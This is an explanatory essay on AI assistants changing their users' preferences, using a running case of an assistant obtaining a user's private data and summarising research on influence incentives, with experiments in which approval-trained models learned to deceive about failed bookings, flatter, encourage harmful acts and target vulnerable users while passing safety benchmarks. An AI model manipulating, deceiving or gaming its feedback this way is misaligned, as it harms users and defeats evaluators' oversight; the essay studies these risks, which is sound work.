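# AI assistants that change what their users want: manipulation, paternalism and consent

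## Assistants, objectives and preferences that can change

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for people who instruct it in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length study written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with her expectations. Developers train such a system to score well on some objective, such as users' ratings, finished tasks or time spent in conversation. The score depends partly on what the user likes, what she asks for and what she is willing to hand over, so an assistant can raise it by changing her preferences as well as by serving the ones she already has. Preference shaping means any change in a user's preferences that an assistant causes, good or bad, intended or not. The ethical problem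 is to determine which preference shaping wrongs the user, and why.

### A running case

Maya sleeps badly and asks her assistant for help. It can do something with what she types in, but it would do better with her location, her calendar and her messages. The location record would show late evenings out, the calendar early starts, and the messages whether she is still writing to people at one in the morning. Maya prefers to keep all three private. Suppose that the assistant nevertheless ends up with access to them. It might have got there in any of six ways:

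- (A) It tells her what the data would add and what the risks are, asks once, and accepts her answer.
- (B) It asks her, but mentions only the benefits.
- (C) It offers confidences of its own ("I find it hard to switch off at night too"), so that Maya feels she ought to tell it something in return.
- (D) It sets sharing as the default. Each time she turns sharing off it asks again, until she gives in.
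- (E) Over several weeks it makes her care less about privacy. No single remark stands out: a joke about people who tape over their webcams, a warm reply whenever she mentions something personal. In the end she offers the data unprompted.
- (F) It does just what it does in E, over the same weeks, because Maya asked it to help her worry less about privacy.

In all six versions, the assistant ends up with the same data and Maya may sleep equally well. If only some versions wrong her, the difference must lie in how the assistant brought about that outcome, what she had authorised, or whose interests the process served.

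Maya's mixture of attitudes is common. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on assistants with concealed aims, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. 72% used AI frequently or daily. Participants tended to trust AI for information, but were more sceptical about giving it personal details or relying on it for advice. A paid online panel doesn't represent the population of either country, but these results suggest that some regular users do guard their data as Maya does.

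### The terms, applied to Maya

A preference is what a person is disposed to choose or value, while a belief is what she takes to be true. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs, which are about what the world is like, from preferences, which are about what it ought to be like. It defines preference broadly to include any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking.

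Version B changes Maya's beliefs. She may value her privacy as much as ever and share only because she underestimates the risk. If so, learning the missing facts would change her mind back. In version E, she knows the risks and no longer minds them, so there is no missing fact that would change her mind back.

Preferences are hard to observe. Economists often infer them from choices ("revealed" preferences), while other researchers ask people what they prefer ("stated" preferences). In version D, the two methods give different answers. Maya's tap on "allow" at the fifth prompt reveals a preference for sharing, but if asked on a quiet afternoon, she would say that she would rather not. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can infer both what a person prefers and how rational she is from behaviour alone, without adding normative assumptions.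 An assistant that learns only from taps therefore cannot tell whether Maya wants to share or is worn out.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may be changed. Maya has one in version F, where she would like to be less anxious. In version E, she may instead want to remain someone who protects what her friends write to her. She may also care about how her preferences change. A person can be content to become less private after reading and thinking about it, and still object if weeks of hints she never noticed led to the same change.

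Autonomy means governing one's life by preferences and judgements that are one's own. E seems troubling, even though the later Maya has no complaint, because her new indifference may not really be hers. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts, and B, C, D and E are all candidates. Legitimate persuasion gives a person reasons that she can weigh and reject, as the assistant does in A. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, because people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. To tell them apart, it would look at whether an assistant repeatedly hides alternatives, exploits worries that the user disclosed earlier, or steers her towards an aim it has not told her about.

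A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any options or greatly changing the money or effort each one takes. The default setting in D is a nudge. The repeated prompts are harder to defend as nudges, because each one makes refusing take a little more effort. Behavioural scientists use the word "sludge" for techniques that serve the designer rather than the person they are used on. Franklin and colleagues give friction as a common form of sludge, which means making something slower or more complicated than it needs to be.

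Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Whether D counts as paternalism therefore depends on the reason for it. It does if the prompts continue because the data would help Maya sleep, but not if they continue because an advertiser pays for location records.

Consent is voluntary, informed permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person. Reading Maya's messages would ordinarily wrong her, but in A she has said yes, so it doesn't. B undermines the "informed" part and D the "voluntary" part. E is stranger because Maya's final permission may be both informed and voluntary, but the assistant has helped shape the person who gives it.

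### Three meanings of "its own objectives"

We might naturally say that the assistant in version E changed Maya to serve its own objectives. An objective here is whatever an assistant's developers train it to score well on, or its operator instructs it to score well on. "Its own" is looser and covers three quite different situations.

The assistant may be following a faulty measure of the user's good. Its developers wanted it to benefit people but scored it on something only close to that. Researchers call the result specification gaming. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate it with a boat-racing game from 2016, in which designers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course. The program circled a loop of targets instead of finishing the race. When the score depends on a person, an assistant can raise it by changing how she thinks or feels. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in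 *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman named Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging better habits, so the assistant soothes her and goes along with the bad diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but in a state that would have horrified her at the start. The same could happen to Maya. If the developers score the assistant on how content she reports being each morning, it may score higher by putting her at ease about privacy than by reminding her of what she is giving up.

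The objective may instead be the operator's commercial interest, in which case the measure can be accurate but track somebody else's good. Gabriel and colleagues observe that commercial aims can lead companies to build systems that keep users engaged or dependent, or that extract information for other uses. *The Hidden Puppet Master* recreated this situation with pairs of assistants. One assistant in each pair supported the user's wellbeing, while the other covertly steered her towards something that benefited the system's owner, with hidden aims that included data extraction and commercial influence. Over a long period, a system's objectives may become encoded in what its users want, and the company could then truthfully say it was giving people what they asked for. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this encoding "preference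 laundering".

Lastly, the model may have acquired a goal in training that nobody chose. Gabriel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program learned to play a platform game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still ran to the right and ignored it. It played as skilfully as before but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Gabriel and colleagues also retell a hypothetical case about an assistant that schedules meetings. Its user liked to meet in restaurants during training, but prefers not to once a pandemic begins. The assistant still pursues restaurant meetings, and lies to her about how well a vaccine works to get her there. Similarly, if a sleep assistant's advice in training was usually better when it had a calendar to work from, it could come to pursue access to calendars for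 its own sake, even with a user whose only problem is a noisy street.

The three may look identical to Maya, down to the wording of the messages, but they call for different repairs. Developers can try to correct a bad measure of Maya's good, but a better measure will not help if the operator is pursuing something else. Correcting the feedback does not fix a misgeneralised goal, Gabriel and colleagues point out, because the feedback was already right; developers have to find new situations in which the wrong goal becomes apparent. The evidence is also uneven, since specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation both occur in existing systems, while Alice and the restaurant scheduler are thought experiments.

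None of the three requires a conscious intention on the assistant's part. Russell (2022) argues this for far more capable machines in *If We Succeed*. People put the objectives in, he says, so we need not suppose that a consciousness emerges and invents its own. His point fits the faulty measure and the commercial interest most directly. A misgeneralised goal comes from training rather than from anyone's instructions, but the program that ran past the coin needed no awareness either. In the commercial case, someone at the company may well intend to change Maya.

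### Where the worry came from

The problem arose before conversational assistants, with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video, post or product a person sees next. These programs infer people's preferences largely from their clicks, and platforms design them to get people to click, buy or stay longer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program which maximises clicks can find items the user likes, but can also change the user so that her clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so moving people towards the extremes increases clicks. He described this as already happening, with grave consequences for democracies.

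That argument makes one claim about incentives and another about what has happened, and the first is much stronger. If a system can affect what its users want, and its score depends on what they want later, then changing those wants can raise its score. It is less clear whether recommender systems had learned to do this by 2019. Changing a person is difficult, and the gain may be trivial compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. A new habit is also not always a new preference, since someone who discovers a channel and watches all of it may only have learned that it exists.

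Experiments give little support to the idea of quick, strong effects. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, ran four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. They varied how partisan the recommended videos were and let people choose among them. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarising effect on attitudes. The researchers could not rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or the slow effects of long exposure, which Russell had described. They also set the recommendations themselves rather than letting a program discover how to alter its users. The study therefore weakens the claim that recommendation systems have already changed their users, but it does not test the argument that such systems have an incentive to do so.

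In 2022 Russell restated the worry more generally. Human preferences can be changed, and a machine might gradually make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda have long shaped people to suit their rulers. Changing preferences also make it unclear whether the machine should help the person as she is in 2022, the person she will be in 2035, or some average of the two.

Franklin and colleagues published their call for a "preference science" in the same year. They argued that behaviour and preferences cause each other, so whoever changes what people do will often change what they want. This was a reply to a familiar defence in behavioural policy, that nudges merely influence behaviour and leave people free to choose. Version D shows how a change in behaviour might change a preference. Maya gives in at the fifth prompt without having changed her mind, shares her location for a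 month, and by the end finds that sharing seems normal. Franklin and colleagues wanted psychologists, economists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists to study such effects together, and to distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, later developed a formal model in which a system's actions can alter the standard by which the user judges them.

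The old worry is stronger for assistants than for recommender systems, because a recommender system chooses from a stock of items, whereas an assistant converses with users, who tell it things. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes a user who keeps returning to talk about quarrels with people close to her. Agreeable replies bring her back and lead her to share increasingly sensitive details, which an assistant with a concealed aim could then use to narrow her choices.

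Still, much preference shaping is welcome. A good music teacher leaves her pupils liking pieces that bored them in the first lesson. Patients go to therapists to stop wanting some of the things they want. Russell himself notes that newborn infants have nothing like an adult's preferences and seem to absorb many of their later ones from the people around them, so a rule against all such influence would forbid upbringing as well as advertising. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and proposes limiting large or rapid change that comes mainly from the system, especially when it leaves the person worse off. It would compare how the person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline system, and cap both the total difference and the size of any single step. These caps would catch an assistant that transformed Maya in a week. On their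 own, they could not distinguish E from F, because her preferences move the same distance at the same speed in both cases, even though she asked for the change in only one.

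## How optimisation can reward an assistant for changing its user

Version E can arise without anyone planning it, as long as the jokes and warm replies earn higher scores in training. To work out when they would earn higher scores, we need a model in which the user can change and the score changes with her. Carroll and colleagues made one by modifying the Markov decision process, a standard tool of machine learning.

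### A decision process with a changeable judge

A Markov decision process describes something that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon. For Maya's assistant, a step might be a day, the state might be what the assistant knows about her week, and the reward might be how well that day's help served her.

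The standard version has a single reward function, which never changes. The same help in the same situation counts for as much in March as in January, whatever has happened to Maya in between. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a set of states of mind that the user could be in, write θ (the Greek letter theta) for any one of them, and adjust the other parts to match:

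- The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that situation s and state of mind θ become s′ and θ′ after action a. An action can therefore change the user as well as her situation.
- Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), which gives the value that a user in state of mind θ would put on action a when it leads from s to s′.

Each reward function assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps that happen while the user is in a different state of mind. Maya can judge today a month of data-based advice given to a later Maya who no longer minds, much as a sober person can judge the messages he sends when drunk.

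θ takes in more than preferences. It includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the user judges a step, so misleading Maya about the risks (version B) changes θ just as wearing away her attachment to privacy does (version E). Carroll and colleagues think that changes of belief or passing mood should generally not count as changes in the reward function. But they take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available method would learn from her feedback at the time, and such methods run these things together.

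We could use the standard process without treating θ specially, by counting Maya's state of mind as one more part of the situation and keeping a single reward function that depends on it. We would still have to decide which Maya's verdict on each day goes into the sum. The obvious choice is to let the Maya of each day judge that day, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, but this can reward the assistant for changing her.

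Their simplest example concerns Bob and a system that, at each step, either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values seeing the material at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values them at 100 and −100. Suppose each step is scored by the values Bob holds at that step. A system that always shows him the material scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Always leaving him alone scores 10H. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30. When there are three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

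Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best when judged from every state of mind the user could reach. They also use the same numbers in a more appealing example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a training app can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once she has some energy. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. So even when the model shows that a system gains by changing someone, the numbers alone can't establish whether the change is bad.

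### Influence compared with what?

An assistant has changed Maya if she would have turned out differently without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing at every step. If the assistant does nothing, Maya's state of mind could follow any of several paths, each with some probability. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences her. If even one of the best policies leaves the probabilities unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

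The definition covers side effects. Suppose that the best advice for Maya's sleep is to read in bed, and that a year later she has come to prefer reading to going out. If every top-scoring policy gives that advice, the objective has an influence incentive, even though her new preference adds nothing to the score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition from earlier research, under which a system has an incentive to change something only if it can raise its score through that change. Carroll and colleagues adopted the broader definition a year later because they doubted the usual assumption that side effects are fairly harmless.

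Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that, under either definition, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on a mediocre strategy. A system can also manipulate people without any incentive to do so. Language models, for example, learn from internet text, some of it manipulative, and may copy it.

The do-nothing policy is the weakest part of this. It is already hard to define for a recommender system, since the page has to show something. Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain content have tried several baselines: posts in reverse chronological order, a different recommender system, random posts, and no platform at all. In one of their own examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as doing nothing, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The policy is even harder to define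 for a chat assistant. Doing nothing could mean a blank reply, a refusal, a search engine or last year's model, and Maya might turn out differently with each.

The comparison also doesn't separate good change from bad. Suppose that all Maya's friends begin to share their locations, and that she would relax about it within a year if left alone. An assistant that keeps her guarded then counts as influencing her, while one that lets her relax does not. We could instead measure change from Maya as she is today, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject that baseline because people change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when they update their beliefs after reading the news. Carroll and colleagues defend the do-nothing policy as a tool for theory, and add that designers should be more careful about influence where that policy is especially hard to specify. That advice is sensible,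 but "influence" in what follows is still a technical term, defined relative to a baseline that somebody has to choose.

### Maya in numbers

Suppose that Maya can be in just two states of mind, guarded or relaxed about privacy. She starts guarded and would stay so if left alone. Each day the assistant does one of three things, with values invented for the example:

| What the assistant does that day | Worth to guarded Maya | Worth to relaxed Maya | Effect on her |
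|---|---|---|---|
| Plain service, using only what she types in | 2 | 2 | None |
| Presses her to share her data | −4 | 0 | Relaxed from then on |
| Data-based service (possible only once she is relaxed) | −1 | 5 | None |

If Maya judges each day by what she wants that day, plain service earns 2H over H days. An assistant that presses on the first day loses 4 that day, because she is still guarded. It then earns 5 on each of the remaining H − 1 days, for a total of 5H − 9.

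| Days | Plain service | Pressing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 | 60 | 141 |

At three days the totals tie, so leaving Maya alone is among the best policies and there is no influence incentive. From four days on, there is an incentive. If the assistant is going to press her at all, it does best to do so on the first day, because each day of plain service before that earns 2 points instead of 5.

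Guarded Maya would be appalled by this, because by her values the month of pressing and data-based service is worth −33, compared with 60 for plain service. But the total uses her values only for day one. It scores the other 29 days by relaxed Maya's values, which she holds only because the assistant pressed her.

Pressing first can also win with numbers other than those invented here. Suppose plain service scores p points a day, a day of pressing loses c points, and relaxed Maya values data-based service at d points a day. If d is larger than p, pressing first wins when H is greater than (c + d)/(d − p). If a day of pressing lost 40 points instead of 4, pressing first would still win from the sixteenth day. If relaxed Maya valued data-based service at 3 instead of 5, it would win from the eighth. The incentive would disappear only if she valued data-based service no more than plain service.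 A developer who increases the points lost by pressing therefore only delays the day from which it wins.

Adding up the verdicts of different selves requires a common scale, which the feedback doesn't supply. A critic may reply that guarded Maya should have registered a stronger objection than −4. If she foresees thirty days of advice built on her messages, and hates the thought, her objection on the first day should grow with the number of days. Carroll and colleagues consider this reply for Bob. Once natural Bob may raise his numbers to block the conversion, Bob the conspiracy theorist may raise his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop.

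The lack of a common scale can produce an odder result. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who wants the system to leave her alone in both her original and her changed state of mind. In her original state she gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the changed state she gives 25 and 20. The margin is the same, but every mark is 20 points higher. A system that maximises the sum of the marks she gives at the time will therefore keep influencing her, against the wishes of both selves, because her changed self gives higher marks. This is a problem for anyone who scores an assistant by star ratings, because a user who has become easier to please looks the same in the data as one who has had better help.

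### Influence that pays in the long run

Maya's case is an instance of a general result, which Carroll and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1. It concerns a user with two possible states of mind and a process in which each action has one certain outcome. Only a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves the user from her original state of mind to the other, and she can't go back. If the average reward per step that the system could earn after changing her is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best average it could earn without ever changing her, then over a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time reward changes her.

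The proof works much like Maya's sums. Changing the user takes a limited number of steps, so the loss is limited, whereas the extra income continues for as long as the horizon lasts. Maya's averages are 5 and 2, so the surplus is 3 a day, and over enough days its total makes any loss from pressing small by comparison.

The theorem does not specify how long is long enough, and its conditions are not the only ones under which an incentive arises. Bob's case does not meet them, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, yet the system still gains by converting him. Real users are also less predictable than the theorem requires. Maya, for example, might delete the app. Suppose pressing has an even chance of driving her away for good, and a day without her scores zero. Pressing first then earns 2.5H − 6.5 on average, which still beats plain service from the fourteenth day. The incentive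 disappears only if the chance of losing her is at least 60%, so the risk of users leaving gives some protection, but in this example most of them would have to leave.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

The obvious remedy is to score the assistant over a shorter period. If training scores a system over ten steps, the system can't try a strategy that needs fifty, so it can't learn one. Version E takes weeks of small remarks, and as Carroll, Chan and colleagues say of recommender systems, nobody becomes addicted in a single step. A short period also leaves too little time for influence to gain more reward than it loses. Over two days, Maya's assistant can press her, but it scores lower if it does.

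Clickbait shows how a short horizon can do harm. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system chooses between ordinary news and a misleading headline. The headline earns more reward at that step because the user clicks on it, but she then feels cheated and loses trust in the recommendations, which lowers the reward from everything she sees afterwards. A system that optimises only for the current step picks the headline whenever she is still trusting enough to fall for it. Its influence on her is a side effect, because it gains nothing from her loss of trust. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account and shows her the news.

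According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn, however, that longer horizons could also make other strategies possible. A system optimised over a long enough horizon to learn that clickbait drives people away may also learn that a daily habit keeps them. Flattery from an assistant could work like clickbait. If the assistant tells Maya that her late evenings are nothing to worry about, she may rate the reply highly tonight but stop trusting the assistant in a month, when she is still tired.

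A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to raise the score, but it also means the score includes their delayed drawbacks. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be open to several kinds at once. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is the best policy exactly when the number of steps is odd. A developer cannot pick a safe horizon without knowing how the assistant might influence its users and how soon they would mind.

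### Where the objective comes from

Everything so far takes the score as given. In practice it comes from some measurement, and the measurement determines which Maya does the judging.

If users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, and the developers train the assistant to collect as many approvals as possible over a whole conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If users instead rate the conversation once, at the end, they judge all of it by the preferences they have by then, so the assistant loses less reward by influencing them. Relaxed Maya looks back on the day of pressing and gives it 0 instead of −4, so pressing first earns 5H − 5 and beats plain service from the second day.

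Engagement means clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. Carroll and colleagues observe that recommender systems trained over many steps usually use engagement as the reward, and since people click or stay according to their mood at the time, this again comes close to real-time reward. They also cite work that optimises chatbots for engagement. A user can be engaged without approving of what she gets. In version C, for example, Maya may keep talking because she feels she owes the assistant an answer.

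Developers might hope to avoid this problem by measuring how the user actually fares. Carroll and colleagues mention systems optimised for educational results and for emotional wellbeing. Maya's own morning report has the same weakness as Alice's satisfaction, since the assistant can raise it by soothing her. If a wristband counts the hours she sleeps instead, her opinions no longer affect the score, and both Mayas would give the same numbers for the same sleep. But if access to her calendar and location helps the assistant add half an hour a night, it still scores higher once she has shared them, so it still gains by making her willing to do so. An objective measure prevents the assistant from raising its score by changing how the user judges the result, but the assistant can still gain by changing a user whose reluctance stands in the way of that result.

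The remaining source is advertising, which ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, began to carry in 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that the company began its test in the United States on 9 February, with logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August OpenAI had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and it planned to enter more markets before the end of the year. Search Engine Journal relays reports from other trade outlets that early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, and that media buyers heard prices of about $60 per thousand views in the first American test. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay. A source told CNBC that the company expects ads to bring in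 less than half of its revenue in the long run.

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's answers remain "independent and unbiased", that conversations stay private and that people keep meaningful control. The news item *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* adds that the company always labels ads and separates them visually from the answers. According to the same item, Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its assistant, Claude, free of ads inside conversations and has used Super Bowl commercials to publicise the decision.

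These are the companies' own statements about themselves. Even if OpenAI fully keeps its promise about answers, that promise only addresses the danger that an assistant will recommend a product because its maker has paid. At $60 per thousand views, each ad view brings in six cents whatever the answer beside it says, so income can grow with the time people spend in conversation. An assistant could therefore increase advertising income by becoming a habit, without ever favouring an advertiser. A subscription business also wants to keep its customers, but it earns nothing extra from an extra hour of chat.

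A company's interest in longer conversations becomes an objective of its assistant only if the company trains the model on engagement or chooses between versions of the model by how much people use them. The launch of ads gives OpenAI a reason to do this, but it is not evidence that OpenAI does.

### The single-reply objection

Much of this argument assumes that training scores an assistant over many steps. A sceptic can answer that chat models don't learn that way. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write replies that the second model scores highly, with each reply scored separately. With a horizon of one step, Maya's assistant loses 4 points for the day of pressing and gets no credit for the later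 gains, so training gives it no reason to press her.

The objection is strong. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that if we treat each reply as one step, the standard method resembles optimising only one step ahead. A model trained only this way has had no chance to practise a campaign lasting several weeks and has never been rewarded for completing one. If Maya's assistant did learn to carry out version E as a plan, some other part of its training must account for it.

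But people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed them. In a one-step version of Bob's example where he gives his verdict afterwards, he gives 100 if the system has shown him the conspiracy theories and made him a conspiracy theorist, and 10 if it has left him alone. Converting him is now the best policy even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception in chat models may have this origin, since a reply can win the comparison by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving something out. They admit that this reading is a stretch, because it treats every word of a reply as a small step that shifts the reader's opinion. The person influenced in training is also an annotator, not the eventual user, so Maya would meet a manner of writing that worked on other people. That could explain a soothing reply, or one that mentions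 only the benefits of sharing, as in version B, but it would not explain a plan.

The score for a single reply may also reflect effects long after that reply. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but by their predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the owners of such a system keep retraining it on its own users' behaviour, it can end up with the same behaviour that long-horizon training would have produced. In each round, the system learns what tended to follow its previous choices and uses this to improve the next ones. The argument assumes that predictions are accurate and users' behaviour is stable, and real systems fall short on both. Even so, it shows that the period the metric covers can matter more than whether the system is trained on one step at a time. If a company rated each of the assistant's replies by whether Maya was still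 a user a month later, it would be training on single replies with a horizon of a month.

Memory makes this more plausible. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends assistants that keep a user's past interactions available and learn continuously from her ratings, corrections, engagement and the flow of the conversation. The paper aims to serve people whose tastes differ from the average. Remembering Maya does not by itself lengthen the assistant's horizon, but it does let the assistant fit each reply to the state of mind that earlier replies have left her in, so small effects could add up. Suppose she rates replies slightly higher when they respond warmly to something personal she has said. An assistant that optimises only for tonight's rating will be warm tonight and again tomorrow, and after some weeks she may have become more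 open in general. That would be version E, even though neither the assistant nor anyone else had planned more than one reply ahead.

Finally, developers can train on whole conversations. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described two such schemes, one that adds up a user's approval at every turn and one that uses a single verdict at the end. They presented both as possibilities and noted that the turn-by-turn version was not known to be common practice. The objection holds only while developers avoid this kind of training, and they have a legitimate reason to use it. An assistant that learns from one reply at a time has little chance to learn that a clarifying question, which is no help in itself, can lead to better advice three turns later. Training on the whole conversation rewards asking the question, but it would equally reward a remark that makes Maya more willing to answer.

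## What experiments and usage data show

An influence incentive exists when policies that influence users score best. This doesn't establish whether training actually leads a language model to try to influence its users, or whether people change when it tries. Researchers have studied the first question mostly with simulated users, which avoids exposing real people to manipulation. They have studied the second by instructing an assistant to steer volunteers. These experiments show how such an assistant can affect people, but not whether training would produce one.

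Studies also differ in what they measure. A belief is easy to record. Maya could rate, before and after a conversation, how far she agrees that companies can be trusted with her data. A single choice, such as her tap on "allow", is nearly as easy. A lasting preference is harder to establish, because her readiness to share would have to persist for weeks, appear in other apps, and survive her learning the relevant facts. Version E ends in a lasting preference, so evidence about beliefs or single choices supports it only indirectly.

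### Training a model on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers picked the conversations with especially high or low ratings and trained the model to produce more like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, which is the kind of data companies get from their users for free.

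The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts and conversations of one or two turns. They covered four kinds of use, and in the first runs all the simulated users gave approval that the model could win by harmful means:

- Users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved when the model supported what they wanted to do. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and even to offer advice on how to go about them.
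- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. They disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.
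- Users asked about politics in a way that gave away their own opinion. The model had tended to agree with them from the start, and learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the model has to produce a slightly manipulative reply by chance before the ratings can reinforce it, and its earlier safety training made such replies rare. Training had similar effects on several models in Google's Gemma-2 family, including one that was more than three times as large.

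The experiment is somewhat circular, since it rewarded models for bad behaviour and then found that they behaved badly. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for advice on harmful actions is unrealistic, and that their simulated ratings don't represent typical users. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real people reward a model for encouraging them to steal. It does show that existing safety training quickly failed once users' simulated approval favoured the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It also weakens the single-reply objection, because the models learned to deceive and flatter in conversations of one or two turns, which left no room for long-term planning.

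The experiment does not show that a model will learn to carry out version E over several weeks. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and predict that better methods would make manipulation more effective. The experiment also did not measure any lasting preference, even a simulated one. The booking model produced false beliefs, much as in version B, and the model that gave advice on harmful actions changed a single choice.

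### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people who confide in a chatbot probably don't reward it for encouraging their worst impulses. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment on personal problems with a mix of users. Most had background notes suggesting that they were independent, and they approved of sensible advice. The rest had notes suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they approved of encouragement. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

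Simple arithmetic explains the result. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users give a point for honest advice and the other two give a point for encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 98 points, while one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards earns 100. The second model loses no points from the 98, because they never see what the other two receive. A smaller minority would reduce the gain without removing it, and the effect showed little sign of fading when the researchers reduced the share further. Any cue in the background notes that reliably separated the two groups was enough, even if it didn't mention gullibility.

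An assistant that remembers its users has many cues about how each one will react. If most users complain when it presses them for data, but a few give in and thank it afterwards, it could learn to press only those few. This danger is specific to training on users' own ratings, because a model ordinarily has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its reply.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Models trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, there was no difference. These benchmarks use general prompts, which seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so a model can have a good average score and still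 consistently give harmful replies to a small group.

### Filters that moved the problem

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, the model encouraged harmful behaviour almost as much as before. Its scores on the public tests still improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safety training was working.

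The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. The researchers tried four versions of the veto. In the first, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful. In the second, it was also given a written set of principles. In the third, it graded harm from one to five, and the researchers removed any conversation graded above two. In the fourth, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

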